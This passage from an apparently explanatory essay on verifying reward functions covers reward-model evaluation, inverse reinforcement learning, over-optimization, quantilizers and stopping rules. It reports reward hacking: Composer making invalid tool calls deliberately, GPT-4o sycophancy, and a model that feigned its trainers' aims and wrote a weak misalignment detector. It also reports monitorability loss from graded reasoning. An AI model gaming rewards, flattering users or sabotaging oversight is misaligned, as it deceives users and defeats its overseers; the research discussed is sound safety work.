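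For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy was related to the resulting policy's regret, but that similarly accurate reward models could lead to policies with quite different regret. The relation was stronger when the reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers than when it was used to train the policy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.1 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.501 and 0.500. With a KL penalty of weight b = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the good answer by e⁸, or about 3,000, in the first case, and by 1.01 in the second. Scaling the scores therefore changes the best policy if the penalty stays fixed. Malik and colleagues cite a related finding that training depends on the variance of a reward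 model's scores as well as on its accuracy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's answers, so accuracy measured on other prompts or answers can be misleading. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a substantially worse predictor of training results than accuracy on the training prompts. Measuring accuracy on the training prompts is an easy improvement, but the policy's answers are harder to cover because they change as it learns.

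### Where the reference could come from

EPIC, STARC and accuracy all require either the intended reward or reliable judgements based on it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, reasoning that a large cluster from different methods is more likely to be right. This helps when the methods make independent mistakes, but models trained on the same reversed labels will cluster around the wrong sign.

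After a refactor, the old code can again serve as the reference. If OpenAI's researchers had compared GPT-2's rewards from the code before and after the 2019 change, using text from the starting model, the KL term would have been zero and the two total rewards would have had a correlation of −1.

For a new objective, a designer might try to infer the reference reward from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires an assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what happens without one. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who sees the policy π knows only that p(R) = π.

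Suppose Alice takes tea whenever she can, and water rather than coffee when there is no tea. The table gives three explanations.

| Explanation | Tea | Water | Coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea best | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the highest reward |
| She likes coffee best | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, otherwise water, whatever the reward |

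The second row negates both the planner and the reward in the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives p(−(−R)) = p(R). The two pairs predict the same choice from every menu, so watching Alice for longer can't distinguish them. But a robot that accepts the second explanation and maximizes the reward it assigns to Alice will bring her coffee.

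The robot can't avoid the problem by hedging. If it serves tea and the second explanation is true, it loses 2 points, the most it could lose. It loses the same amount if it serves coffee and the first is true. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average under either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever a robot does, some reward compatible with the behaviour gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

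When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Negating both takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the negated pair is about as simple as the original. The pair in which Alice doesn't care is also among the simplest, since it contains little besides her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these pairs, because it has to specify the strength of each bias.

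Pairs that are "about equally simple" can still differ in length by enough to matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the true pair to be shorter, and which pair is shorter may depend on the programming language.

### Assumptions that settle the sign

If Alice usually takes what she prefers, the first explanation is right. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, and common models of choice build it in. Suppose she picks tea over coffee with probability

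1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(tea) − R(coffee))))

If she picks tea 88% of the time, β times the difference in reward is about 2. Her choices fit β = 1 with a difference of 2 and β = −1 with a difference of −2 equally well. Skalse and colleagues require β to be positive in their version of this model, which fixes the sign of the difference. Reward models for language models rely on the same assumption whenever their training raises the score of the answer a labeller chose.

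The designer can also fix the overall sign with one known preference. If the designer is sure that Alice would rather not scald herself, that rules out the complete negative of her reward. But Alice could still have a planner that seeks the best outcome for injuries and the worst for drinks. To rule that out, the designer must assume that she plans the same way for both. One trusted comparison can't confirm every sign here, just as it can't for the separate terms of a written reward.

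Alice's statement that she prefers tea helps only if the designer assumes that she is mostly sincere and knows what she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat speech as part of the policy, so a planner that makes her choose the worst drink could also make her say the opposite of the truth. They add that people's judgements of their own values and rationality change with the order of the questions and differ between cultures.

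The objection is still reasonable in practice. Question order may change how much people say they like tea, but it seldom makes a lifelong tea drinker say they prefer coffee. The theorem proves that the sign has to come from an assumption, but it gives no reason to doubt the usual one. The sign errors in GPT-2 and in published formulas came from code and notation, not from misreading which answers people preferred.

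Biases and false beliefs create more serious doubt. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, somebody who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and calling is sensible under either, given what she believes. Reading the program she follows could settle which reward she has, provided a variable named "probability of winning" means what its name suggests. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could also help, though an observer would again have to make assumptions about how she plans.

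Even when the designer assumes the right model of choice, a person's answers may not fully determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the person's preferences. If Alice prefers tea to water and water to coffee, a robot can't infer from this whether she would choose a gamble between tea and coffee over water. Choices with random errors can reveal more, because she will make fewer errors when she values the options very differently, but only if the errors follow the assumed formula.

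### A finite set of questions

Checking whether an agent's reward agrees with a person's takes less information than inferring the person's reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test that all agents with the right objective, and no others, will pass. In the basic case, they assume that the tester knows their own reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent plans perfectly for its own weighted sum of the same features.

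Suppose the coffee robot always delivers and can choose among the hurried run from the earlier example (3 steps, a spill half the time), the careful run (6 steps, no spills) and dawdling for 20 steps without a spill. Let w₁ be the robot's weight on each step and w₂ its weight on each spill. The designer's own weights are −1 and −10, which make the careful plan best. The robot agrees if it prefers careful to hurried and careful to dawdling:

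- (6 − 3)w₁ + (0 − 0.5)w₂ > 0, so w₂ < 6w₁
- (6 − 20)w₁ > 0, so w₁ < 0

On a graph with axes w₁ and w₂, each condition holds in a half-space, here one side of a straight line through the origin. Both conditions hold in a wedge, and any robot whose weights lie in that wedge will choose the careful plan.

| Robot's weights (step, spill) | Careful over hurried | Careful over dawdling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
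| −1, −10 | 2 | 14 | Passes |
| −2, −20 | 4 | 28 | Passes |
| −1, −5 | −0.5 | 14 | Fails |
| 1, −10 | 8 | −14 | Fails |
| 1, 10 | −2 | −14 | Fails |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails |

The test accepts the doubled weights, which express the same objective, and rejects the wrong signs and the spill penalty that is too small. It also rejects zero weights because the inequalities are strict. This matters because a robot with zero weights could choose any plan, including a bad one.

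In a larger task, Brown and colleagues write one inequality for each pairing of a best action with a worse one in every state, then discard those that follow from the rest. For a grid with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two inequalities remained. They require the robot to prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ground, and crossing ground to entering water. If the tester can read an agent's rewards directly, checking k features takes at most k readings. But if the tester can only ask which action the agent would take, no test is certain, because an agent that chooses partly at random might answer differently next time.

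People seldom know their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences between simulated drives. When a program stood in for the person, the best tests were fully accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

The assumption that the agent plans rationally has the same role here as the assumption about Alice. A robot that uses one reward to answer questions and another to choose its actions could answer every question correctly and still hurry.

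Passing the test also doesn't show that the reward gives the right weight to a feature missing from the test. Suppose the robot's reward includes +5 for every person it bumps into. All three plans avoid people, so this weight is multiplied by zero in both inequalities and the robot passes. Then a short cut opens through a crowded lobby, where the robot would take 4 steps, spill nothing and bump into two people. Its reward for the short cut is −4 + 10 = 6, compared with −6 for the careful plan, so it takes the short cut.

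Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They argue that a neural network can learn complex features, and that newer methods let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person tells it and ask for new ones. These techniques would help the coffee robot only if the designer had ranked some runs in which it bumped into people.

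## Does training the agent reveal a wrong reward?

Most developers check a reward by training an agent on it and looking at the result. They don't have to state the intent formally, and the agent may find behaviour that no reviewer imagined. Training exposes large errors early if somebody examines what the agent produces. Subtler errors may appear only after long training or after release, and some never show in the score.

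### Errors that show in samples

Training is designed to raise the reward, so the reward usually rises whether it is right or wrong. If the coffee robot's step reward has the wrong sign, its return climbs from 18 to 30 as it learns to arrive at step 20 instead of step 8. A graph of these returns looks like successful learning. The designer can find the mistake by watching one run, or by working out in advance that no run should return more than 7. Anyone who had read a few samples during GPT-2's reversed run would have seen the problem immediately.

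Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, found two errors in its reward by watching what the agent did. One involved the tools that Composer calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, a task that Composer could solve 30% of the time would give an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded attempt in effect counted as 0. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

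The other error was in a part of the reward based on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This is harder to notice in a transcript than a deliberately broken tool call, because a clarifying question is often the right response. A developer who read a handful of transcripts could easily approve every question in them, since the problem was how often the agent asked.

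### Scores that keep climbing

Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a recurring pattern in training with human feedback. The reward climbs throughout the run, while results on separate evaluations improve for a time and then decline. The model also earns higher rewards on new prompts, unlike an overfitted model, which does well only on examples it has seen. Testing it on new prompts with the same reward model therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

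Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in 2023. As Lambert recounts, they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which stood in for true quality, peaked and then fell. The rising scores did not show when this began. The fall came later and was gentler when the reward model used for training had more parameters.

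A second reward model can help find the point where a language model starts exploiting the first. Researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with both, so a gap between the scores would show that it was exploiting quirks of the one used in training. But a mistake that labellers make consistently appears in both halves of the data, so both reward models learn it and no gap appears.

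### Random rewards that raised accuracy

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with a meaningless reward can sharply raise accuracy even on an independent benchmark with known answers, which seems a safer check because the reward can't distort its marking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Every response earned either 1 or 0, and only the rule for earning 1 changed between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

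| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third row, Shao and colleagues kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the truth, so the reward still favoured reasoning that was mostly sound. The coin-toss reward can't have worked that way, because it ignored the response. If a bug had attached each reward to a random response, the designer would still have seen accuracy rise by about 21 points.

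Among the other models, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. Training on the meaningless rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more.

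They tested this explanation by changing how often the model wrote code. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When they gave the reward for a boxed answer only to responses without Python, the gain disappeared. But the reward for wrong answers worked just as well on MATH-500 with the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation.

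It is still puzzling that coin-toss rewards favour any habit, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the pushes up and down should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the response. With a limit of 20%, pushes on a token with a probability of 0.1 stop at 0.08 and 0.12. For a token at 0.9, downward pushes stop at 0.72, but upward pushes never reach their limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

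The gain did not appear in the main experiments without clipping, though some repeated runs with different random seeds improved and others got worse. With clipping, changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% still led to gains of 15 to 20 points, but a chance of zero led to no gain. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain mainly to clipping.

Another proposed explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Results from one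 mathematics competition fit this. On its 2024 problems, accuracy rose by 10.2 points with rewards assigned by coin toss and by 15.3 points with correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data was collected, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Contamination in Qwen can't explain everything either, because other model families sometimes show the effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to a partly trained version of OLMo-2 and replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem. These prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly. *Checking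 the Checkers* mentions another argument, that clipping has too small an effect to matter and the strength of the model decides the outcome. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations, and argue that training should at least raise scores more than a better prompt does. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting accuracy considerably.

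Whichever explanation is right, a designer can train a second copy of the agent on random rewards and subtract its gain from the original agent's. In the Qwen experiment, this leaves 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points as evidence for the correct reward. The comparison is more informative with a model from another family and a benchmark newer than the model.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what was in the reward and why the checks failed.

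OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

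A useful signal can make a reward favor flattery over honesty if it has too much weight. In a made-up example, the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.95 and the flattering one 0.81. The two tie when the thumbs signal's weight reaches a third, and above that the flattering answer scores higher. Every term in this reward has a sensible purpose, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

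OpenAI's offline evaluations before release looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

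The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that uses them again. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their vague unease was more valuable than its lack of numbers suggested.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a version before release. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good. The sycophancy tests can catch only a fault that OpenAI now knows about. Blocking releases on qualitative evidence could catch other faults too, since testers can sense that something is wrong before anybody can name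 or measure it.

### A taste for goblins

A reward can also favour something too minor for any evaluation to detect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI measured this in November 2025, when a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal habits. The numbers did not seem alarming, and nobody yet knew the cause.

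The cause emerged after GPT-5.4, when the habit grew stronger. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

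OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. OpenAI also found many creature words in examples used to train GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become training material and reinforce the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Employees testing that model noticed the goblins immediately and had to suppress them with an instruction in the prompt.

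The comparison that exposed the reward is a simple ordering test, which OpenAI could have run before training if it had suspected a problem with goblins. Training led OpenAI to suspect one, but only after several model releases. By then, removing the faulty reward was no longer enough to remove the habit.

### Reward hacking in production training

The goblins were harmless, but a November 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found that a faulty reward led to much more serious behaviour elsewhere. The blogger thezvi quotes the study's abstract and discusses its findings in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers started with a model that had only had general training on text and used specially written documents or prompts to teach it ways to cheat. They then trained it on some of the real coding environments that Anthropic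 uses to train its models.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to behave badly on other tasks. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share its trainers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's code, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its own misalignment.

Training it on human feedback with ordinary chat prompts only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have approved it. According to thezvi, removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help either. Three measures did:

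- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- using more varied situations in the safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting

With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour did not spread to other tasks. thezvi plausibly suggests that a model rewarded for something it thinks is forbidden learns to do forbidden things in general. Permission removes that association. Oliver Habryka, quoted by thezvi, objects that developers can't simply permit cheating on tasks that matter. He is right about the reward, because inoculation only limits the side effects and leaves the reward as faulty as before. Closing the loopholes addresses the fault itself, and even partial success helps. thezvi reports that the effect was roughly half as large when cheating failed half the time.

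The researchers told the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover the tricks unaided. But it shows that the first visible sign of a faulty reward may appear in a task that the reward didn't score.

Agents can also try to work out how they are scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

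### Faults that leave the score unchanged

If a reward omits something, such as the coffee robot's spills, the score can't reveal the omission. A reward computed from the wrong input can be just as hard to notice. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers try to keep this reasoning out of the reward, because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real plans. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anybody noticing. A separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples.

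Training gave no obvious sign of the error, since a model can earn high rewards and produce good answers whether or not the reward model receives its reasoning. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If the error affects 8% of examples, the chance of missing it in this inspection is about one in 4,000, but if it affects 0.01%, the chance is about 99%. For rarer errors, developers could use a metamorphic test, changing only the reasoning in many recorded runs and checking whether the reward changes.

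How much harm these errors did is uncertain. Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that the accidents are the main cause. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally scored its own models' reasoning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds this mostly convincing and says that the evidence removes about 80% of the added concern.

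Even if the reward doesn't score the model's reasoning, that reasoning may not reveal what the model has learned. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found that training on a misspecified reward can by itself make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor looking for reward hacking.

An agent can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. A coding agent may write clear code because the user wants it or because it expects the grader to reward it, and it earns the same score either way. In 2026, OpenAI described an experiment that tries to separate the two. Researchers train a model on invented documents that state what the grader prefers, such as one style of loop over another. If the model then adopts that style, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that the user prefers the style, or the documents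 may only have primed it to use the style. The researchers therefore make the grader's stated preference conflict with that of another authority, such as the user or the developer, so that the model can't satisfy both. Ordinary training seldom contains such a conflict, and when it does, the score favours the agent that follows the grader.

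## What limits the harm when a reward cannot be confirmed?

A designer who can't confirm that a reward is right can prepare for it to be wrong. The agent can treat the reward as evidence of what the designer intended, or it can stay close to what people ordinarily do. Someone can also be ready to stop training. Some of these precautions help when the reward leaves something out but not when its sign is reversed.

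### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive in, because the reward has no penalty for lava. But the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is acceptable, because the engineer never considered lava.

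The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let w̃ be the written weights and w a candidate for the true ones. Let φ̃ be the average features of the runs that w̃ produces in that environment, such as the number of steps on grass. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward, and w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β sets how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a w that scores all behaviour highly does not become more probable for that reason.

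No run in the original environment touches lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, and every value of it stays as probable as before. The robot samples candidate reward functions from this distribution and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the candidates penalise lava heavily, so the robot drives around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grids. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each cell instead of the cell's terrain type. Robots that used the inference avoided lava better than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one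 lava cell for the target.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good, like the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

The inference helps only with outcomes that were absent from the environment the designer considered. For example, the coffee robot's hurried run spills half the time in the designer's corridor. Since the written reward leads to that run, the formula treats the spills as part of the behaviour the designer wanted, which lowers the probability that the intended reward penalises spills heavily.

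The method fails in the same way when the reward's sign is reversed. Suppose the designer wants prompt delivery but writes +1 per step, and the robot starts out considering two intents equally likely, promptness (c = −1) and delay (c = +1). The written reward leads to arrival at step 20. Compared with arriving at step 3, that scores 17 points worse if the designer wants promptness and 17 points better if the designer wants delay. At β = 0.1, the formula gives delay a probability of 85%. At β = 1, the probability of promptness drops to about 1 in 24 million. The higher β is, the more the robot trusts the designer and the surer it becomes of the wrong sign. A robot that began 99% sure of promptness would still be 95% sure at β = 0.1, but the correct sign would then come from the starting probabilities, which somebody also has to write.

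### A cap on unusual behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which doesn't maximise its reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of a maximiser whose task is to win money on the stock market and which ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans people would carry out. It ranks these plans by reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, with common plans more likely than rare ones.

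The limit on harm takes two lines to derive. If people choose plan a with probability p(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability p(a)/q if the plan is in the kept fraction and 0 if it isn't. (A plan on the boundary counts in part.) The probability is therefore never more than p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) h(a)

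The last sum is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that. The reward determines which plans the quantilizer keeps, but the bound holds for any choice of plans, even if the reward ignores spills or has every sign wrong. If every sign is wrong, the quantilizer picks from the worst tenth of the things people do.

Suppose human couriers always deliver the coffee and are equally likely to arrive at any step from 3 to 20. Their average return is −1.5. A quantilizer with q = 1/6 keeps the arrivals at steps 3, 4 and 5 and averages 6, one point below the best policy. If both signs in its reward are wrong, it keeps steps 18 to 20 and averages −9 under the correct reward. A maximiser with the same faulty reward never delivers and returns −20.

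The cap would also have limited the damage from GPT-2's reversed reward. If the starting model wrote sexually explicit text 0.5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most 5% of the time, whether or not the reward's sign was reversed. Sampling ten continuations and keeping the highest-scoring one has the same limit, because ten samples are at most ten times as likely as one to include a given text. The KL penalty in the GPT-2 experiment was much looser, since it let a typical continuation become about 22,000 times as likely.

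The main drawback is weaker performance, because the cap applies to good plans too. If one ordinary plan in a million is brilliant, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it at most once in 100,000 tries. Lowering q to one in a million would let it pick that plan every time, but would also allow a million times the ordinary harm. *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on LessWrong, suggests setting q according to how much risk is tolerable, and describes the idea as still theoretical.

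The agent also has to choose a whole run at once. If the coffee robot applied q = 0.1 separately to each of 20 moves, the factors would multiply, and the limit would be 10²⁰ times the ordinary harm. The limit also depends on how much harm the ordinary behaviour does. Ten times the harm done by careful couriers is tolerable, but ten times the ordinary harm from running a power station may not be.

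### Two authors with the same mistake

In the theorem-proving example, the coffee robot's designer found the wrong sign on the step term by stating the intent twice, as a formula and as an ordering. Two people could write these statements separately, and a program could search for runs that the two statements rank differently. If each designer independently reverses a given sign in one project out of 100, both will reverse it in one project out of 10,000 on average.

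Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether people's mistakes are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once on two of those.

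About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

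Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, disputed the result with his former students. They said that the programs were casual classroom work with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in UCLA's published studies. They added that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested for this statistically. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, had already reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

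Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, though they claimed only that independence failed for one problem. A second specification still helps. If shared slips were ten times as common as independence predicts, both designers would reverse the sign once in 1,000 projects, a tenth as often as one designer alone. Two faulty radar programs might give different wrong answers, which would reveal a problem, but two wrong signs always agree because a sign can be wrong in only one way.

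A second author can also expose a specification gap by remembering spills when the first forgot them. If each author has a 30% chance of thinking of spills, two independent authors both forget 49% of the time, and five all forget 17%. But if spills are hard to think of, more authors will help less than this.

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many from one specification. Ten versions written by the same model seem even less likely to fail independently than versions written by students at two universities. They would also share any error in the specification, so a designer would do better to ask people with different jobs, such as the courier and the cleaner, to state the intent.

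If two versions of a program or reward disagree, the system can stop before anyone knows which is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A developer could likewise pause training when a separately written reward starts to rank the agent's runs differently from the reward in use.

### When to stop a run

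The GPT-2 researchers suggested letting labellers stop a training run, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull an Andon cord to stop the production line. This helps only if labellers can see what the model produces during training. In some of the project's experiments, they rated only text from the original model, before training began, so they would have had no reason to stop the run.

An automatic rule for stopping training has to measure something other than the reward, because the reward rises during training even when it is wrong. If the coffee robot's step reward has the wrong sign, the return rises as the robot takes longer to arrive, so a rule based on the return never stops the run, while one based on arrival time does.

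To catch a reversed reward sign in a language model, a developer could choose pairs of good and bad answers before training and pause if the bad answers become more likely relative to the good ones. In the earlier example with three continuations, the model initially wrote the kind continuation about 1.5 times as often as the rude one. Training with the score reversed made the rude continuation 36 times as likely as the kind one, so the ratio would have moved the wrong way long before training ended.

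A specification gap is harder, because the rule must track a quantity that the designer left out of the reward. The developer can track many quantities without knowing which will matter, such as the length of answers or how often the agent asks questions, and have a person look when one changes sharply. But tracking many quantities produces false alarms. If 100 quantities each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

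OpenAI had a stopping rule for its most capable models by August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitors that raise these alerts check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. They can detect the effects of a wrong reward if it leads to one of these, but not if it teaches a model to flatter users.

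### Safety cases for training

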